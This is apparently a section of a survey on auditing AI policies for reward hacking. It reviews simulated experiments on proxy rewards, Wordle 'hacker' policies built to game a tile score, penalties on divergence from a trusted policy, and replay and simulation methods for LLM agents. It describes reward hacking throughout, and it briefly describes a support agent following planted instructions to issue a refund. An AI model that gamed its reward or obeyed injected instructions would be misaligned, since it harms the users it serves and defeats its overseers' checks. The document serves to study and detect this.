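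## Simulated tests with a known but withheld true reward

In a simulation, researchers can tell whether a policy that earns more proxy reward than its predecessor has improved or learned to hack the proxy. They define a true reward, hide it from the method they are testing, and use it afterwards to check the result. An auditor of a real purchasing assistant has no true reward to compare against, but these experiments can show how a method fails before anyone depends on it.

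What an experiment tests depends on what the researchers hide. If the logged rewards are accurate and the researchers hide only the target policy's value, the experiment tests coverage. If they give the method only a proxy reward, it also tests valuation.

### Policy mismatch and horizon in practice

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to an Atari game. They used each estimator to estimate one policy's value from a log of another policy, and measured the true value separately by running the first policy 10,000 times. The logged rewards were accurate, so these tests examine only coverage.

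No estimator was consistently best. The most dependable one, which mixes a fitted model with doubly robust correction, came within 10 percent of the best result in 30 percent of the conditions. The best form of importance weighting did so in less than 5 percent.

The researchers started with a short task and two similar policies, then either lengthened the task or made the policies more different. They chose the two changes so that both gave the same maximum weight for a whole trajectory. For example, a maximum single-step weight of 2 over eight steps gives 256, as does 16 over two steps. Lengthening the task made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while making the policies more different made them about 100 times less accurate. An auditor therefore can't assume that estimates for a short task are accurate if training has changed the policy sharply.

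In the Atari game, which had 1,000 steps and rich visual input, no fitted-model method clearly beat a simple average of the logged rewards, which ignores the target policy. Most estimators also have settings to tune, and Voloshin and colleagues point out that practitioners have no proper validation signal for doing so.

### An early detector based on a trusted policy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They trained policies of increasing size on each proxy. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell abruptly once the policy reached a certain size.

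One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true goal was short commutes. Small models learned to merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger models learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because most cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Because these changes came with little warning, Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could catch them without seeing the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy that people had verified as acceptable. The detector ran the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, measured the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the current situation. Its suspicion score was either the average or the range of these distances.

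The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (bad ones) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
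| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost omitted | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. The range of distances worked best on the epidemic task and worst on one of the traffic tasks, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which measure suits a new case. The test sets were also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of a bad and an acceptable policy, so one pair changes the score by almost five percentage points. More fundamentally, the trusted policies were acceptable but not the best possible, so a policy could also differ from them by being better.

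### Building reward hackers in Wordle

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, examines whether an auditor with only an old policy's logs could tell a reward hacker from a policy that had merely changed.

In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the correct place, a yellow tile one that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a grey tile one that isn't in the word. The author limited the game to 156 words and used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with only half a billion parameters. With so few words, the author could compute the exact probability of every guess, so the importance weights contained no estimation error.

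The true reward was a graded score that gave more credit for solving the game in fewer guesses. The main proxy was the average value of the colored tiles, with yellow tiles worth more than green ones. Before training on any proxy, the author required that a competent player score at least 1.5 times as much on it as a random player, and that its correlation with the graded score be at least 0.30. The main proxy passed with a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67. A proxy that counted only yellow tiles failed both tests.

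All the policies started from one model, which had learned from 24,000 example moves by a rule-based player. The author trained this model further, mainly by rewarding solved games, to get the logging policy. The logging policy then played 2,000 games with 15 percent random exploration, so every word had some chance of appearing.

The author first tried to create a hacker by training the ancestor on flawed proxies, and failed seven times. Some of the resulting policies just got better at Wordle. One solved 68 percent of its games, compared with 57.5 percent for the ancestor. The author calculated that exploiting the average tile score would score only 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing normally. Rewarding the total tile score, which favors longer games, raised the advantage to about 1.2. The policy then started to prolong its games, averaging six guesses at one point, but the average had fallen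 to 3.75 by the end of training. Removing the penalty for departing from the ancestor didn't produce a hacker either.

The author therefore built hackers by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another player. The teacher was a script that picked the guesses with the highest expected tile score and avoided solving the game. Four of the resulting policies had a higher proxy reward and a lower graded score than the ancestor, and the author used three of them in the off-policy evaluation:

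- The heavy hacker learned from 16,000 examples and solved only 12.5 percent of its games.
- The light hacker learned from 4,000 examples and solved 24 percent.
- The late-solving hacker learned from a teacher that chased tiles for the first four or five guesses and then tried to solve the game.

The late-solving hacker would be the hardest to notice in practice. It solved 64.5 percent of its games, compared with 53 percent for the ancestor, so anyone watching the solve rate would call it an improvement. But it solved them later, and its graded score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

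The evidence for that fall is weaker than for the other two hackers. Compared with the ancestor, the late-solving hacker did worse on 35 percent of the secret words, better on about 36 percent and equally well on the rest. An earlier candidate had seemed to fall further, by 0.051, but two repetitions gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. Its first evaluation had accidentally used different secret words for different policies, and the author withdrew the claim that it was a hacker. The late-solving hacker, by contrast, was tested on the same 200 words as the ancestor. An accidental rerun gave identical results, but it repeated the same random choices, so it wasn't an independent check.

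### What the Wordle logs revealed

The table compares each policy's actual proxy reward with the estimate from the logs. It also gives the effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games. Before seeing the results, the author decided to trust an estimate only if this share was above 0.05. The "floor" column gives the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would almost never make except when exploring at random.

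| Policy | Graded score | Effective share | Guesses at the floor | Actual proxy reward | Estimated proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift (similar training, different settings) | About the same | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.397 |
| Sixth failed hacking attempt | About the same | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.382 | 0.396 |
| Bad policy (lower proxy and true reward) | Lower | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.355 | 0.365 |
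| Real improver | Higher | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Withdrawn hacker | About the same | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.563 | 0.504 |
| Light hacker | Lower | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.443 | 0.321 |
| Late-solving hacker | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.524 | 0.507 |
| Heavy hacker | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The three estimates above the threshold were accurate to within about 0.015. They also correctly showed that the bad policy earned less proxy reward than the logging policy, which earned 0.396. Below the threshold, some estimates were exactly right and others were badly wrong. The light hacker earned more proxy reward than the logging policy, but its estimated reward was lower than the logging policy's. An auditor without the true values could not tell the good estimates from the bad ones.

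A collapse in effective sample size did not distinguish hackers from other policies, though the author initially thought it might. All three hackers had a share of 0.00 and the benign drift policy had 0.64, but the real improver, which roughly doubled the graded score, had only 0.03. A collapse did not reliably indicate poor play either, since the bad policy kept a share of 0.12.

The late-solving hacker's largest importance weight was only about 64, but the log still appears to lack most of the games this hacker would typically play. The effective sample size can't be smaller than the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight. The hacker's effective share of the log rounds to 0.00, which means fewer than 10 effective games, so its weights must add up to less than 640, or less than 0.32 per game. In a log with good coverage, they would average about 1. An estimate that didn't correct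 for the missing weight came out at 0.194, far below the actual 0.524. An auditor can check the average weight of any log without knowing the true reward.

### How far to trust the exploration-floor signal

The share of guesses at the exploration floor separated the policies better. Random exploration gave each of the 156 words a probability of about 0.001. A guess is at the floor if the logging policy gave that word little more than this minimum. The share was at most 0.05 for the benign policies, 0.12 for the bad one, and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers.

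This share and the effective sample size measure different things. If a target policy is almost certain to choose a word at the floor, that one guess multiplies the game's weight by about 1,000. The real improver rarely made such guesses. It mostly chose words that the logging policy also had a reasonable chance of choosing, but the two policies' probabilities for those words were very different, and those differences multiplied over several turns.

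The author suggests using the floor share to decide which policies to test first, and doesn't call it a hacking detector. The withdrawn hacker justifies this caution. Its floor share was 0.12, the same as the bad policy's, although its graded score had not fallen. A cutoff of 0.05 would wrongly flag it as harmful. A cutoff between 0.12 and 0.15 would pick out the three hackers but miss the bad policy, and nobody could have known to choose that range before seeing the results.

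The signal may also reflect how the author made the policies. The three hackers and the withdrawn candidate all imitated teachers designed to chase tiles. The real improver imitated the same kind of teacher as the ancestor, so it preferred familiar words. The author did not build a hacker that uses familiar words or an honest policy with unusual preferences, and doesn't know whether either is possible in this game. In other tasks, a hack can use familiar actions. In the earlier example of the suspect seller, the base policy already recommended the harmful machine to 1 percent of buyers, and the hack was to recommend it more often.

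### Comparing a hacker with an equally distant honest policy

A diagnostic might separate hackers from the benign drift policy only because the hackers are further from the logging policy. To check this, the author looked for an honest policy whose importance weights had about the same variance as a hacker's.

This was impossible for the heavy and light hackers. When the author made the drift policy random enough to match the heavy hacker, it solved only 24 to 28 percent of its games. Making it even more random still did not match the light hacker. For the late-solving hacker, the author made the drift policy less random, which brought its variance to 0.84 times the hacker's. It then played better than the logging policy, solving 69 percent of its games with a graded score of 0.347.

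The author compared the two policies on six diagnostics, each computed on 20 subsets of the log: the effective sample size, the evenness of the weights, the share of weight held by the top 1 percent of games, the largest weight, the variance of the weights and the estimated proxy reward. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic had to separate the policies and track the gap between their estimated proxy and true rewards. Its correlation with that gap, ignoring the sign, had to exceed its correlation with the weight variance by at least 0.15.

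None of the six passed. The effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44, below the required 0.50. The effective sample size, the evenness of the weights and the share held by the top games had each separated the two policies perfectly. An auditor could therefore have seen that the two policies differed from the logging policy in different ways, but not which of them was hacking.

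This test can't rule out that a useful diagnostic exists. With 20 data points, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.74, so results just above and just below the passing threshold would provide similar evidence. The hacker's estimated reward gap and the diagnostics also came from the same unreliable weights, which could create a correlation between them.

The study used one small model, one logging policy and one random seed for the off-policy estimates. All the hackers exploited the same flawed proxy. They were also artificial, so a hacker that emerged from reinforcement learning might leave different traces. The games had at most six turns, while an agent's task can have hundreds of steps. The author tested only estimators based on importance weights. A fitted outcome model might estimate a hacker's rewards well even when the weights collapse, but the author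 left that for future work.

### Similar behavior with different results

A large departure from a trusted policy doesn't prove that a policy is bad. A policy can also behave similarly to the trusted one and still perform differently, as *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows in a simulated hotel.

The hotel's policy sets room prices according to the time, the number of rooms left and the state of the market. Zhu and Chang started with a policy whose target price never changed and had several programs edit it. The programs received only summaries of how the policy's prices differed from those of a benchmark pricing rule in 12 broad types of situation, such as early bookings in a strong market with many rooms left. They received neither the benchmark's price for any particular situation nor the revenue, which was the withheld true reward.

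Zhu and Chang then measured each edited policy on 5,000 new episodes. They compared its prices with the benchmark's by adding up the differences in how often each policy used each price level. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. The table gives it for all episodes pooled, for each episode separately and then averaged, and for the situations the benchmark encounters.

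| Policy | Revenue per available room | Pooled distance | Distance per episode | Distance in the benchmark's situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct conversion of the summaries into prices | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree-search editor | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language-model editor | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
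| Guided search with a larger budget | 99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |

The tree-search editor's policy was closer to the benchmark than the language model's, both in the pooled comparison and in the benchmark's own situations. But it earned less (98.91 compared with 108.47), and even the unedited starting policy did better. The tree search tried only 500 candidate policies, compared with the language model's 2,500, but a larger budget did not solve the problem. The guided search tried 2,461 candidates and reached a pooled distance of only 0.074, but its policy still earned 99.70.

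For example, suppose the benchmark for a simpler hotel charges $200 on busy nights and $100 on quiet nights, which are equally common. A policy that does the reverse has a pooled distance of 0, but it loses guests on quiet nights and charges too little on busy ones. Comparing prices within broad regions helps, but the same mistake can still occur inside a region.

In a further test, Zhu and Chang gave the language model summaries with the region labels shuffled, so the errors it read about were real but attributed to the wrong regions. The pooled distance was 0.294, almost as small as with correct summaries, but revenue fell to 94.30. This test used only 200 model calls, compared with 2,500 in the main run, so the smaller search may explain some of the fall.

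The per-episode distance was a better guide to the edited policies, and it ranked the language model's policy first. But it was also unreliable, because the starting policy had the largest distance in the table and still earned more than the tree-search policy. The study used one simulator, one benchmark and a single main run of the language model, so it shows that behavioral similarity can mislead but can't show how often.

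Checking revenue alone has the opposite weakness. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how a pricing policy can match a reference hotel's revenue per available room while filling too many rooms at low prices. A hotel that fills 80 percent of its rooms at $125 earns the same per available room as one that fills every room at $100. The paper therefore also compares occupancy, average price and how often each policy uses each price level. Zhu and Chang's language-model policy shows a mild version of this pattern, filling 79.6 percent of rooms at an average price of 136.21, while the benchmark filled 77.0 percent at 141.31.

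### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

The correlated-proxy theorem measures distance by occupancy rather than by action probabilities. To test whether occupancy works better in training, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed proxies and penalized them for departing from a base policy, using one measure or the other. They then scored each policy with the withheld true reward.

Three of the five environments were versions of the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes on a small grid, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. In the fifth, a language model answered requests, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one standing in for the true reward.

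In simulations like these, the experimenters choose the true reward. In their insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues used the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that emphasized the cost of insulin. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, using health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that, given enough training, a policy could hack the larger reward model they used as a stand-in for the true reward.

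The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For each type of penalty, it shows the result for the version and strength that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
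| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not tested |

Without a penalty, training led to reward hacking in all five environments. The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in all four environments where the two differ. The gap was small in traffic and large in the insulin task, where the action penalty failed to improve on the base policy. In that task, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changed its action probabilities but would gradually move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

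The two penalties are equivalent for the language model, which gives single responses, but the choice of divergence measure still affected the results. Laidlaw and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained policies' answers with the base policy's. The five policies trained with a chi-squared penalty won between 52 and 54 percent of the comparisons. Those trained with the more common KL penalty won between 12 and 54 percent, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. In the epidemic test, however, the best result came from a KL penalty on occupancy.

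These experiments tested ways to prevent hacking during training, so they don't directly show that an auditor could detect it by measuring occupancy. The training program estimated the chi-squared divergence after discarding the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, which kept training stable. An auditor who did the same could underestimate the divergence of a policy whose harmful behavior is rare, because the discarded values would include the largest weights.

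The table also makes the penalties look easier to use than they are, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. In the traffic task, halving the best strength of the occupancy penalty gave a similar median but very inconsistent runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 on the table's scale. Halving it again brought back severe hacking, with a median of −54.

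Their theorem gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. For the chi-squared occupancy penalty, the best strength in all four environments was about a fifth of the standard deviation. The formula gives that value when r is about 0.98, and three times as much when r is 0.8, so a developer who doesn't know r could easily choose a penalty that is too weak or too strong. Making it very strong to be safe can also lower the true reward. In the insulin task, five times the best strength gave a true reward of −113.3, worse than the base policy's −72.6.

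## Re-running language-model agents from a chosen step

An auditor who has access to the agent, not only its logs, can restart it from an intermediate step of a recorded run, have it act differently, and observe the result. This avoids importance weights, whose products become unusable over long tasks. It also shows how much error comes from changing one step in the record and keeping the rest, which takes less compute.

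### Why a recorded run cannot be edited

Suppose a purchasing assistant searched one large shop, opened the page of a premium washing machine and recommended it. The auditor wants to know what it would have recommended if it had first asked about the buyer's budget. The buyer's reply would probably have changed the assistant's next search. The log contains the results of the old search, so everything recorded after the changed step comes from a conversation that would not have happened.

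Single questions don't have this problem. Developers who want to send each question to the cheapest adequate model can collect every model's answer once, then score any selection rule by looking up the answers it would have chosen. Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap* that developers now also switch models during agent tasks, but still evaluate most of these switches from logs. An auditor would make the same mistake by using old logs to judge whether a trusted model would have done better from a certain step onward.

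| Method | What happens after the changed step | What it requires | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The evaluator reuses recorded steps or outcomes | Logs | The recorded steps belong to a different history |
| Branching rollout | An agent continues live from the restored step | The agent and an environment that can be reset | Random variation between runs |
| Learned simulator | An agent continues, and a model predicts how the environment responds | The agent and logs that cover the new situations | Wrong predictions, which affect later steps |

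### Forking coding agents

Gonuguntla measured the error of replay on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems in which a run succeeds if the agent's final code change passes the benchmark's tests. The agents used two language models from the Qwen3 family, a small one with 4 billion parameters and a larger one with 14 billion. Each run could take up to 50 steps. The experiment had four stages:

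1. One model worked on a task until it finished or ran out of steps.
2. Gonuguntla selected the points 30 and 70 percent of the way through that run.
3. For each point, a program started a fresh copy of the environment, repeated the recorded commands up to that point, and loaded the recorded messages.
4. The other model then continued live to the end. In a separate control fork, the original model continued from the same point.

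The control forks are needed because two runs of the same model can differ by chance. Only a difference beyond that seen in the controls is evidence that the switch had an effect. Errors in restoring the environment are unlikely to explain the results. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same success or error code as before, although matching codes don't guarantee identical output.

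The study used about 900 rollouts in six sets of 30 tasks. The table shows how much of the rest of the run changed. "Actions changed" is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. "States still valid" is the share of the remaining recorded steps that came before the first difference.

| Switch and fork point | Actions changed, control | Actions changed, switch | States still valid, control | States still valid, switch |
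|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large, 30% | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large, 70% | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small, 30% | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small, 70% | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

Switching models changed 61 to 94 percent of the later actions. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77 percent of cases, and only 3 to 8 percent of the recorded states remained valid. Later switches invalidated less of the record, partly because more of the work was finished when the new model took over.

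These measures compare the exact text of commands. If the new model lists the same folder with a slightly different command, they count a change even though no file is different. They may therefore overstate how far the runs diverged in substance, but the controls were measured the same way, and the switches produced more measured change than the controls in all six sets.

Gonuguntla set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0. In principle, the model then always picks the most likely next token and repeats itself exactly. The small model still departed from its recorded run in 90 to 96 percent of control forks, and the large one in 50 to 53 percent. The two models used different compressed number formats, and processing several requests together can change the rounding enough to alter a choice. An auditor who forked the small model's run early and saw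 94 percent of the actions change might attribute all of the changes to the switch, although 67 percent would have changed without it.

### Changed outcomes and wrong predictions

Five forks ended with a different outcome from the original run, and in all five the model had been switched. None of the 359 control forks changed the outcome. Switching to the larger model solved one failed task at the early fork point and another at both points. Switching to the smaller model made a solved task fail at both points.

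The results on outcomes are weaker evidence than the results on actions. The original runs solved only 0 to 3 percent of tasks, or at most one in each set of 30, so the outcomes had little room to change. If switches and controls were equally likely to change an outcome, all five changes would fall among the switches about 3 percent of the time. But the five changes come from only three tasks, and counting each task once raises that chance to about 12 percent.

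Gonuguntla then tested a replay method that predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own complete run on the same task. It agreed with the live result in 97 to 100 percent of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. In five cases, either the prediction or the live result was a success, and replay was wrong every time. It missed three successes and predicted two that did not occur. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. (These are not the same five cases as the changed outcomes, because replay correctly predicted failure for the two forks that lost a solved task.)

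Five cases are too few to estimate how often replay fails. The replay rule was also Gonuguntla's own version of an assumption common in log-based evaluation, not the exact procedure of a published benchmark. The study shows that replay evaluates agents in the wrong situations, but no one has tested whether this would make an auditor rank two capable agents wrongly.

### Finding the step that mattered

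An auditor can also fork a run, without changing the model, to find out which decision led to a bad result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with planted instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The command that issues the refund does the harm, but it follows from the agent's earlier decision.

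Shah's method restores the state before a step, lets the same model choose again, and runs the task to the end several times. The auditor then compares the distribution of outcomes with the original run. But choosing again at an early step also means choosing again at every later one, so a harmless first step can seem important because the re-run gives the agent another chance at the later decision that mattered. To address this, Shah picks the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

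This rule doesn't work well when two mistakes jointly cause a failure. Shah then uses Shapley values, which measure how much keeping a step's recorded action changes the failure rate, averaged over many combinations of the other steps. In an artificial process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost none. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. Shah validated both methods on artificial processes with known causes, not on real agents whose failures had independently established causes.

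*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adds that a step may have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent chooses later. An auditor who reads the record looking for visibly harmful actions could easily miss such a step.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies branching to search agents. It deletes one document from the results at a chosen step, re-runs the agent from there, and attributes every later difference to the missing document. That attribution is sound only if an unaltered re-run would repeat the original. Gonuguntla's controls show that unaltered re-runs can differ from the original even at temperature 0, so an auditor should also re-run the agent with the document still in place.

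### What branching requires

Branching needs an environment that a program can restore. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an environment forkable if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original one. To train coding agents, their method tries a different action at up to four steps per run, follows each new branch to the end, and rewards the original action according to the difference in success. They first reran each task three times and kept 3,472 that behaved consistently.

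The extra branches increased training compute from 188 to 321 H100 hours for the same number of ordinary runs. The trained agent solved 41.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7 percent for an agent trained the usual way for the same length of time. A noisy comparison at each step can be enough for training because the errors average out over thousands of runs, but an auditor examining one step in one run needs a more precise comparison.

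The auditor has to repeat each branch many times. If 5 of 10 continuations succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 24 to 76 percent. The auditor needs about 290 continuations with each choice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a different choice lowers the failure rate from 30 to 20 percent. Even then, the result is an average over possible continuations and doesn't show how the original run would have ended with a different choice.

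A live shop is harder to copy than a folder of code. Prices and stock change, a test order may charge someone's card, and a buyer who has read one recommendation can't forget it before reading another. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. An auditor studying a purchasing assistant would often have to simulate the shop and the buyer.

### A simulator learned from logs

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes one such simulator, called ADWM. It is a diffusion model, a type of model that starts with random noise and gradually removes it to produce a plausible result. Each step of a simulated run works as follows:

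1. A network compresses the current observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers.
2. An adapter converts these numbers into a form that the evaluated language model can read, and the model chooses an action.
3. The diffusion model generates the numbers for the next observation, based on the action and the history so far.
4. Further networks predict the reward and whether the run has ended.

ADWM repeats this until the run ends and averages the estimated scores over many runs. It generates each observation all at once rather than word by word, so an early wrong word can't distort the rest of the observation, but errors still carry over between steps.

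The researchers tested ADWM on four kinds of task: answering questions, doing science experiments in a text game (ScienceWorld), doing household chores in another (ALFWorld), and shopping on a simulated website (WebShop). They made five versions of each trained agent by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its actions with random ones. The table compares the true and estimated scores of the original agent and the completely random one. A rank correlation of 1 means ADWM put all five versions in the right order.

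| Task and agent | True score, original | True score, random | Estimate, original | Estimate, random | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| ALFWorld, first version | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| ALFWorld, third version | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

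ADWM ranked the versions much better than the standard estimators did, but its estimates were far too high. Across all versions, the true scores were between 0 and 0.25, while the estimates were between 0.36 and 0.79. The two random ALFWorld agents follow the same policy and never succeed, but ADWM estimated their scores at 0.54 and 0.78, using simulators trained on different logs. An auditor who compared estimates across the two logs would prefer a random agent to a trained one that succeeds 15 percent of the time.

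The rankings are also less certain than they appear from the correlations. Each correlation in the table is based on five versions of one agent, and the 95 percent interval for the first ALFWorld agent runs from −0.91 to 1. The table's correlations use estimates averaged over five random seeds. With single seeds, the correlation for the third ALFWorld version ranged from −0.50 to 1.00. Reward hacking is also harder to detect than added random actions, because an agent that hacks its reward acts purposefully and may earn a higher proxy reward.

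ADWM also depends on coverage. It steers each simulated observation toward futures where the evaluated agent's actions are likely. The paper states that this reproduces the agent's behavior exactly if the simulator has learned the logs perfectly. But the formula multiplies by the agent's action probabilities without dividing by those of the logging policy, so in general it still favors trajectories that were likely under the logging policy. According to the paper, ADWM omits the division because the logging probabilities are often unknown, and the effect is to keep the simulation close to the logged data.

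This is a serious limitation if a bad strategy takes the agent somewhere the log doesn't cover. If the purchasing assistant discovers a seller's hidden rebate page and the log contains no such page, ADWM will probably generate something that resembles an ordinary product page. The experiments included agents whose action probabilities differed greatly from those of the logging policies, but none whose behavior lay entirely outside the logs. An auditor also cannot rely on the simulator's training measures, because the researchers found no consistent relation between its prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates of an agent's score.

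### Checking simulators against live runs

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators by replaying an agent's simulated actions in the real environment. One simulator was a language model that predicted the next response from a description of the environment and the history so far. The other, Trace2Env, also used a reference book compiled from recorded runs and kept a separate list of current facts, such as which objects the agent was holding.

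| Environment and simulator | Agent's success when run live | Success in the simulator | Success when its simulated actions are repeated live |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In ALFWorld, the success rate in the prompted model's simulation differed from the live rate by only 4 percentage points, so an auditor who compared the two averages would have considered the simulation accurate. But almost none of the runs that succeeded in simulation worked in the real game. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the real game doesn't support. The prompted model wrongly predicted that the object would be in place, and the rest of the simulated run was consistent with that error. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would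 happen, and the agent then found the right command.

The test is strict because it repeats a fixed list of actions. An agent running live might notice an unexpected response and recover, so a low score doesn't mean the agent would fail. The test still shows that the simulator's responses were wrong in ways that mattered. Trace2Env is also limited to what its recorded runs reveal, and for ALFWorld those were 40 successful runs.

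Other studies describe similar errors. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports invented facts, contradictions and unnoticed changes in the simulated state. In *OccuBench* (2026), simulators invented rooms, left people out of a list and enforced rules that were not in the instructions, so agents with the right strategy failed. Two stronger simulators agreed on which of two agents was better in 24 of 28 comparisons, but they could both be wrong about the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that simulated practice can improve agents' performance on real tasks, provided the simulator starts from a detailed description of the situation. Training agents is a less demanding use of a simulator than predicting how a particular agent would behave.

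Simulated users introduce their own errors. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the language model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information and objected less when something went wrong. An assistant that pushes buyers toward a bad machine would therefore probably meet less resistance from simulated buyers than from real ones.

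### Accurate warnings and harmful interventions

Predicting that a run will fail if left alone doesn't show what would happen after an interruption, so an auditor can't avoid simulating alternatives just by training a monitor to recognize runs that are about to fail and interrupting them. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that ranked a step from a failing run above one from a successful run about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

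On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 to 38 percent, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70 percent. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57 percent of the time without interruptions, 51 percent when the monitor chose when to interrupt, and 49 percent when interruptions came at the same rate but at random moments. The damage therefore came mostly from the interruptions themselves rather than their timing. Many agents were already on course for a correct answer at the first or second step and abandoned that course.

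Vasudev and colleagues express the effect with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

so intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, with r about 12 percent and d about 56 percent. The threshold is then 82 percent, so the formula predicts a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

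The estimate of d is rough because an agent that fails 89 percent of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks. Some of the apparent rescues and ruined runs may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next without any intervention. Control runs with the same model would show how many. This noise can make both r and d look larger than they are, but it doesn't bias the overall change in success.

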